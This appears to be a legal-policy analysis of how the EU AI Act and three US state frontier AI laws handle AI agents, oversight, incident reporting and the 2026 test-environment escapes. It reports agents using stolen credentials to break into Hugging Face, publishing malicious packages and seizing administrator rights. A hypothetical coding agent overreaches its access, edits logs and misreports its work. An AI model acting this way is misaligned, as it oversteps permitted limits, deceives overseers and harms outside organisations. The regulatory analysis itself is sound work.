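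By the time a recruiter sees the agent's ranking, the agent has already searched for candidates and written to them. A stop button prevents further messages but cannot recall those already sent. Suppose a recruiter who checks only the shortlist spends five minutes per run and notices 3 of the 20 violations, while a recruiter who reads the full record of actions spends 25 minutes and notices 15. Over 1,000 runs, reading the full record increases review time from about 83 hours to 417.

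Gardhouse and colleagues identify related problems with automatic controls. A kill-switch that shuts an agent down after a certain event works only if someone anticipated the event, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state. They also find that providers must design oversight measures, but deployers, the organisations that use the system, have no clear duty to implement all of them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so a provider can narrow this gap by using those instructions to require approval of each message. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the general duty to follow instructions extends to complex oversight arrangements.

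Logging matters more for agents than for classifiers. A classifier's log needs little more than the application, the label and the software version, and an investigator can usually rerun the case. The recruitment agent's log has to include its searches, messages, saved notes and permissions. Rerunning the agent may give a different result because websites and candidates' replies change, so the log may be the only reliable evidence of what happened.

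Someone also has to read the log. An auditor who checks 50 of the 1,000 runs at random has about a 35% chance of missing all 20 violations, and would need to check about 140 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The deployer has to keep logs and monitor the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a light burden for the organisation that chooses the agent's tools and permissions.

### The argument about untraceable drift

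Nannini and colleagues make the stronger claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Behavioural drift is a change in a system's behaviour during use. For example, the recruitment agent might keep notes on whom employers hired and, after six months, start ranking people with career gaps lower, even though nobody had released a new version.

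The Act allows changes that the provider foresaw in its original assessment. An unforeseen change that affects compliance is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) and normally requires a new assessment. A provider that cannot trace the drift cannot show which kind of change it is or be sure that the system still performs as declared.

The claim is narrower than it may seem, because it concerns only untraceable drift. A system whose changes nobody can follow will almost by definition struggle to meet duties on recording, monitoring and correction. But not every agent that learns during use drifts untraceably. The provider could have the recruitment agent rank the same 200 test CVs every month. If people with career gaps fell in the ranking, the provider could delete the notes and restore the earlier behaviour.

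This would probably be acceptable under a broad reading of robustness and risk management. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies, which does not necessarily mean explaining the model's internal workings. But monthly tests reveal only the changes that someone thought to test for, and permission limits do not prevent unfair rankings, because the agent can produce them without exceeding any permission. The claim by Nannini and colleagues is therefore convincing for an agent with unrecorded memory and no regular retesting, but less convincing when the provider can detect and reverse drift without fully explaining it.

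### Standards still in draft

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into methods engineers can follow. A system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is writing them. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

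Nannini and colleagues describe the other main drafts as they stood in January 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Providers must consider how autonomous and adaptive the system is during operation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and oversight (Articles 12–14) | Its scope includes supervision of systems that take many steps |
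| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | It will influence which aspects of performance providers measure |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | It treats open-ended code execution as a risk and raises the question of where to enforce permissions |

An agent's degree of autonomy does not affect its classification under the high-risk rules, but it is a factor in the risk management draft. Two agents in the same high-risk class could therefore need different safeguards because one works with less supervision.

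The supporting measurement standards seem less suited to agents. Nannini and colleagues list standards for language processing, computer vision, and tasks such as classification and recommendation. The recruitment agent's shortlist fits well under "recommendation", so a provider could measure the ranking by a recognised method and still learn nothing about the agent's improper searches or messages. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the accuracy standard offers metrics and general methods but no thresholds for passing.

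Most of these drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues reasoned from the drafts' known scope and the text of the Act, and the final standards may differ. They also cite The Future Society's prediction that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati work there, so the prediction and their paper are not independent of each other.

### Signs of influence so far

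The Act led directly to the standards, which the Commission requested to support it, and to academic work on compliance. Nannini and colleagues produced a twelve-step procedure for agent providers because the Act's requirements did not give them one. However, this work interprets legal duties and does not include experiments on how to supervise agents.

Companies may also change how they describe their products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they want to sell a high-risk system. A company could follow this advice by changing its sales materials and contracts without changing the agent.

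Research on limiting agents' permissions originated in the security field. Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers responded to agents faster than regulators did, citing a list of the top ten risks in agentic applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. In early 2026 the cybersecurity standard did not yet reflect this work, which had come too late for the drafting. If the final standard requires similar limits, the law will spread an idea from security research to more companies.

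It is unclear whether Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 have led developers to change their logging, permission limits or oversight studies. Companies have other reasons to do this work, because logs help engineers find faults and customers do not want agents to misuse their passwords. Product documentation that links a log or control to one of these articles would be good evidence of legal influence. It would also be good evidence if a provider added detailed action logs to its recruitment agent but not to a similar travel-booking agent, which Annex III does not cover.

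## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's high-risk rules, a provider chooses its own metrics and usually assesses its own compliance. California, New York and Illinois rely on companies even more heavily. They require large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. State law defines the models, the risks and the reportable incidents. But each developer decides what a phrase such as "long-range autonomy" means in its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks a commitment that uses the phrase.

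California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act and then rewrote it through *S. 8828*, which the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

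### One template, three versions

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, and their definitions support this.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | A machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs | Same | Not defined; the act borrows a definition of "AI" from another state law |
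| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Reportable incident | Four categories | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
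| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The phrase about autonomy sets no minimum level, so it excludes no more software than the similar phrase in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. New York's change to how its definition describes objectives is more relevant to safety research. The original RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". Developers could have argued, though weakly, that the act did not cover a model pursuing a goal nobody had set. The amended act removes that argument by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives".

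A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed by its developer for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks. This definition depends partly on what the developer meant to build, unlike the EU definition, which depends on what a model can competently do. A company could therefore train a protein-design model using more than 10^26 operations and not be covered by any of the three laws.

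The 10^26 threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward it, so a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds it. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used that much compute itself or intends to, so a firm that lightly retrains someone else's frontier model is not covered. New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, but none of the three current laws has such a rule.

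The threshold also determines which incidents a developer has to report. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, its developer has no duty to report an incident, however serious. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations suggests that such models are common. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about them. California's whistleblower rules, however, cover foundation models of any size, so they protect a safety employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from a model below the threshold.

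### Where the laws mention autonomy and control

The laws use the vocabulary of agency in several places, sometimes for what a model can do and sometimes for what it has done.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "varies in its level of autonomy" | Definition of an AI model (California and New York) | A property of the system, with no minimum |
| "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Thresholds in a developer's framework | A capability |
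| "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Catastrophic risk | Behaviour, and how closely people supervise it |
| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Catastrophic risk | Behaviour |
| "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Risks from internal use, in the framework | Behaviour |
| "loss of control" causing death or bodily injury | Reportable incident | Behaviour that has already caused harm |
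| "deceptive techniques" that subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable incident | Behaviour that demonstrates a higher risk |

The definition of catastrophic risk uses autonomy to exclude some harms. It covers large-scale harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

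Suppose two criminal groups each use a model to do $2 billion of damage to hospital computers. One group picks the targets and approves every command, while the other gives the model a single instruction and then leaves it unsupervised. Only the second attack clearly fits the definition, because people supervised the first. A developer that tested only for what the statute describes would measure how well its model attacks alone, and could ignore how much the model helps a skilled hacker.

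Companies' own thresholds can be broader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines "High" cybersecurity capability as removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model can meet this threshold by automating whole attacks or by finding and exploiting important software flaws, so the definition also covers models that help human attackers.

None of the three laws defines "loss of control", although the EU's Code of Practice does. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers state whether they could shut a model down. That requirement came closer to something an engineer could test, but it is not in the enacted law.

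### What a developer has to detect

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased frontier model as a coding agent on its own computers. On Saturday 6 March 2027, an engineer tells the agent to speed up some software tests on ten approved machines. The agent finds a password in a file and uses it to start 300 more machines. It then edits the monitoring log so that the extra machines appear idle, and reports that it used only the ten. Nobody is hurt, and the extra machines cost $40,000.

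Three of the four incident categories do not apply, because they require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, so this category would not apply even if the agent had copied its own weights to an outside server. Loss of control is also reportable only if it results in death or injury. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk presumably requires damage on a catastrophic scale.

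That leaves deception. To decide whether the event is reportable, the developer has to establish four things:

- **The agent used a deceptive technique.** A false report could be a mistake, but an edited log is better evidence of deception. The developer will discover the edit only if it keeps a second record that the agent cannot change.
- **It deceived the developer.** The engineer works for the developer, so this condition is met. An agent that misled a customer about the customer's own systems would probably not meet it.
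- **It did so to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.** Altering the log in ordinary use qualifies. The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, so written reasoning in which the agent planned to hide the machines would help to prove the point.
- **The deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".** The laws give no measure for this. The developer might repeat the task 1,000 times in simulation and find that the agent tampers with the log in 12 runs. Someone must then judge whether that makes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely.

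The last condition is the hardest to meet and depends most on research. A developer would need evidence of how often the agent behaves this way and what it could do with the freedom it gained. Companies already run tests of unsanctioned behaviour and cyber skill that provide some of this evidence, but there is no accepted method for combining the results into an estimate of catastrophic risk.

The deadlines depend on when the developer knows enough. Suppose investigators recover the true log and finish their simulations at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 10 March, and the combined evidence supports a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but the company's safety committee doesn't formally reach that conclusion until 3 p.m. on Friday 19 March.

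| State | Deadline if the clock starts with the facts | Deadline if it starts with the formal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| California | 25 March | 3 April |
| New York | 13 March, 3 p.m. | 22 March, 3 p.m. |
| Illinois | 13 March, 3 p.m. | Does not apply |

California's word "discovering" could refer to either date. New York's law mentions both dates and probably requires a report by the earlier deadline, since the clause on reasonable belief would otherwise have little purpose. In Illinois, the period starts only when the developer learns the facts. All three laws shorten the period to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which this one does not.

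"Facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" is an objective test, so a company can't postpone the reporting deadline in New York or Illinois by putting off its committee meeting. It can, however, postpone the deadline by not collecting the facts. A developer without a tamper-proof log might never learn of an incident and so would have nothing to report. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the laws do not specify what it should monitor.

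### The breach that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" whether any of the three state definitions would cover the breach.

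Deception is again the only category that could plausibly apply. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a deceptive technique. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but the exclusion for evaluations may not apply because the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Snow's reading is reasonable, but a court could reach a different one.

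New York's original act would probably have covered the breach. It defined "safety incidents" to include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. An incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt or deceived. This definition was closer than any current state definition to what researchers measure when they test for unsanctioned behaviour.

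New York's original wording was also very broad. Agents constantly take steps that no user has requested, such as opening a file to check a setting, so whether a step counted would have depended almost entirely on the condition about increased risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York dropped the wording when it brought its law closer to California's. The states now share a definition, but it fits an agent acting on its own less well than the one New York dropped.

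After the breach, OpenAI asked California to go beyond incident reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. Developers would then have to look for such behaviour before it had hurt anyone.

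OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might still be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and delayed frontier research. The breach better explains that work than SB 53, which did not require it.

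### A company's own words as the legal standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards based on them, and the risks of using models internally. The state does not set any of the thresholds. Legislators noted in the act that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the law made an existing practice binding. If a company does not comply with its framework, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

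The first public dispute over this arrangement began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on three sets of tests, which used hacking competitions, known flaws in web applications and simulated networks.

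The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its own rules and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at the High cyber level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

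OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI's compliance with California law therefore depended on how to read its own document and on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the law does not mention.

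OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card clarified what the company had meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

OpenAI cited proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts as evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to assess this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the ability was absent, because an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model could take on "long-running tasks" and had shown "proficiency in autonomous operations" in the cyber tests. Neither phrase necessarily refers to long-range autonomy,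 but an outsider could reasonably think it does.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two properties. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because its proxy tests had not shown any. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would probably have applied even on its own reading of the framework.

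SB 53 gives a court limited help with such a case. Its good-faith exception covers reasonable but mistaken statements about risk or compliance, but not a failure to comply with the framework, so honestly misreading the framework is a weaker defence to that charge. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which slightly favours the Midas Project. But it does not specify whether ambiguity in a framework counts against the company that wrote it.

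The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The argument resumed after the Hugging Face breach, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, which mentions no ruling or penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models in the breach clearly had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly operated on their own for days. This supports his view of the newer models but does not settle the February case, which concerned an earlier model.

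After the breach, Calvin and Johnston thought that the models had probably reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. However, the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the ones used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. SB 53 had made compliance with the framework compulsory in January, although Nolan describes it as a voluntary commitment.

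According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI announced in August that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical cyber threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. A threshold in a company framework can evidently interrupt development. But the pause is poor evidence of the law's effect, because OpenAI also had the recent breach to consider.

### Whether the wording of frameworks changed

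Holding companies to their own written promises gives them a reason to write vaguely. For example, company A might promise extra safeguards for models with "significant long-range autonomy", while company B promises them for any model that succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a professional 40 hours. If each then builds a model that succeeds half the time on 45-hour tasks, B must apply the safeguards or risk a penalty, but A can argue that 45 hours is not significant. Safety researchers would prefer B's promise because they can check it, but it exposes B to more legal risk.

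Other rules, however, encourage developers to set specific, measurable thresholds. New York requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail". From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of whether a developer has substantially complied with its framework duties, and an auditor will find it hard to certify compliance with a threshold that nobody can measure. The EU Code also requires measurable risk tiers from its signatories.

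The changes since January 2026 show no common direction. OpenAI's clarification in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card made its commitment narrower than the Midas Project had read it, because the safeguards now apply only when two conditions are met instead of one. Meta broadened its framework by adding loss of control. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies also revised these documents before the law existed, as when OpenAI stopped tracking "model autonomy" as a category.

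SB 53 may eventually produce better evidence of its own influence. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company explains that it reworded a threshold so that outsiders could test it, researchers can examine that stated reason. However, a company could change a threshold on the day it releases a model and publish the change four weeks later, or it could put a clarification in a system card and claim that this did not modify the framework.

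The documents most relevant to loss of control will not be public. California law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Researchers outside the companies therefore cannot tell whether the reporting requirement has improved the assessments.

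### Which definitions California will review

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria favour compute over measured capability, because a company can plan its compute but can only forecast what the finished model will do. Verification is harder in either case, since many developers do not disclose their training compute.

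The mandatory review does not include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", although the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the definition of the second. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. All three states let developers meet their reporting duties by following a designated federal rule that is at least equivalent, and Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits. A designated federal rule that defined reportable incidents by an agent's behaviour, without requiring deception or injury, could close the gap in all three states without any of them amending its definition.

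## "Placing on the market" and the AI agents that left test environments in 2026

California's frontier AI law applies to developers based on the computation they use, so a company can have duties under it for a model it has never sold. Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on a commercial event called placing on the market. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

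### Why the duties begin with a sale

EU legislators modelled the AI Act on their laws on toys, lifts and machinery. Those laws are based on the assumption that a product becomes a danger to the public when it leaves the manufacturer. If a prototype toaster catches fire in a laboratory, the damage normally stays there, and workplace safety rules cover it. The date a product is first supplied is also easy to establish, and regulating from that point lets the EU bring foreign manufacturers under its law without inspecting their workshops abroad.

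A company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. In its guidelines on these models, the European Commission lists the usual ways of doing this, such as offering a download, an interface for programmers, or a chatbot with the model inside. The list also includes using the model for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". A developer that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers' accounts to close would therefore have duties under the Act.

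Three provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that someone developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service, though not "testing in real world conditions".
- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model.

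Section 2.2 of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with these provisions. The Commission writes there that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities. From then on, providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce the risks. The Commission said in a statement to Soares that these duties last until the model is retired.

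One way to reconcile the texts is to say that placing a model on the market creates duties retroactively. Suppose two companies each have a model in testing, and both models escape on 1 June. The first company releases its model in September, so it had duties on 1 June, while the second shelves its model and had none. Neither company could have been sure on 1 June whether it had duties, and the second could avoid them by never releasing its model. A company is right to keep a dangerous model off the market, but that should not excuse it from explaining how the model got out.

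### What the companies reported

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the breaches | July 2026 | From April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Organisations entered | Hugging Face, with accounts or applications on several other services | Three | Three |
| Models | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | A Gemini model |
| Public statement | 21 July | 30 July | 18 September |
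| Company's explanation | Misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards | Closer to an operational failure than a misaligned model | Not misalignment |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the details. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and shared what they found on an unauthorised message board. From 10 July they used Hugging Face customers' login details to get into the platform, where they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

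The internal research model drove the main break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, by then OpenAI's flagship product, played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.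 The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The breaches by Google's Gemini also happened in tests that Irregular ran. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage.

### The Commission's response

When OpenAI made its announcement, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. On 31 July senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that by the next day the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic.

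Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, though the unit that does the evaluations has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Answering the Commission's questions also became compulsory, as its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had pointed out (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

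By 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. Soares reports that the Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office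 had found insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company over the July disclosures.

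### Whether the Act reaches an escape

An unnamed Commission official described narrower enforcement than the lifecycle guidelines suggest. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

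The comparison does not help the Commission much. Governments deal with laboratory leaks through rules written for laboratories, and Article 2(8) excludes most laboratory activity from the Act. Affecting the market is also different from placing a model on it, which requires somebody to supply the model commercially. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. In his view, the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

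Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions" because the Act is product legislation. He pointed to the EU's directive on product liability, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the loss of control.

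Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources described a case of this kind, which would treat the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that an escape is a kind of sale, but it would still have to show that the company was the provider of a general-purpose model at the time. The answer may differ between models.

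The case that the EU AI Act applies looks fairly strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI was already selling this one. The case is harder to make for the internal research model, because OpenAI says it never intended to release it. OpenAI could rely on Article 3(63), and perhaps on Article 2(6) if a court accepted a company's product research as "scientific".

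The Commission could reply that its guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the research model shared its pre-training run with a product already on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model that was already on the market. The legal status of the breach may therefore depend on whether they shared a run, which has no bearing on how much harm the research model did. OpenAI has said only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

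The exception for real-world testing probably does not settle the matter, because the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave their test environments.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission already has the powers it needs and should give the AI Office the staff and political backing to use them. The powers he listed were access to models, independent evaluations, required safeguards, and the restriction or recall of dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The last of these would achieve little here, because the model was never for sale and OpenAI has already deactivated and encrypted it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a point similar to Soares's, that providers can say they have shut a model down and moved on to another. He suggested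 that regulators could instead restrict internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems, which would directly address the cause of these breaches.

### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

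- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

None of the 2026 breaches is known to have hurt anyone, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The third result fits best, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, but that would depend largely on whether the private data OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face, or the rows that Claude reached, contained information about people. Hugging Face could also argue that the intrusion seriously harmed its property, but the Act does not define how much harm is serious.

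The RubyGems case suggests that the Commission reads the duty broadly. It considered a report necessary for an incident that began in a test, although the known facts do not clearly show any of the four results. It may have relied on the Code of Practice, whose signatories also commit to reporting cyber incidents. Either way, its position is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase, unless the contact with RubyGems itself counted as an effect on the EU market.

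On any reading, the definition leaves out near misses, as the definitions in US state law mostly do. OpenAI's timeline includes several. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights on an internal service, which failed on 4 July under the load of their activity. These events stayed within OpenAI's systems or did no known harm outside them, so OpenAI probably had nothing to report until the agents entered Hugging Face. A safety researcher would have learned more from the June events than from many incidents that meet the definition.

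### The least protected phase

The damage an agent can do depends on its abilities, the systems it can reach and the controls around it. Selling the agent does not change any of these by itself. Companies often add controls before a sale, so the same model can be more dangerous in a test than as a product.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity test with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

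A strict reading of the research exclusions therefore exempts the phase in which a model has the fewest safeguards. Suppose a company sells a translation service built on a model with systemic risk, and the service has no tools or access to other systems. The model's provider has the full set of duties. If the same provider tests a stronger, unreleased model as an agent with a faulty barrier between it and the internet, the provider may have no duties, although of the two only the test could have led to a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

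There is still a good reason to exempt testing, because developers run dangerous tests to learn how a model behaves before customers get it, and heavy duties could lead them to run fewer. Benifei, too, wants clearer rules and dissuasive fines rather than a ban on research. A rule that applied only when a test could affect outside systems would not affect most research, but it would have to depend on what the test is connected to instead of the product's stage of development.

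### Incentives to test, record and disclose

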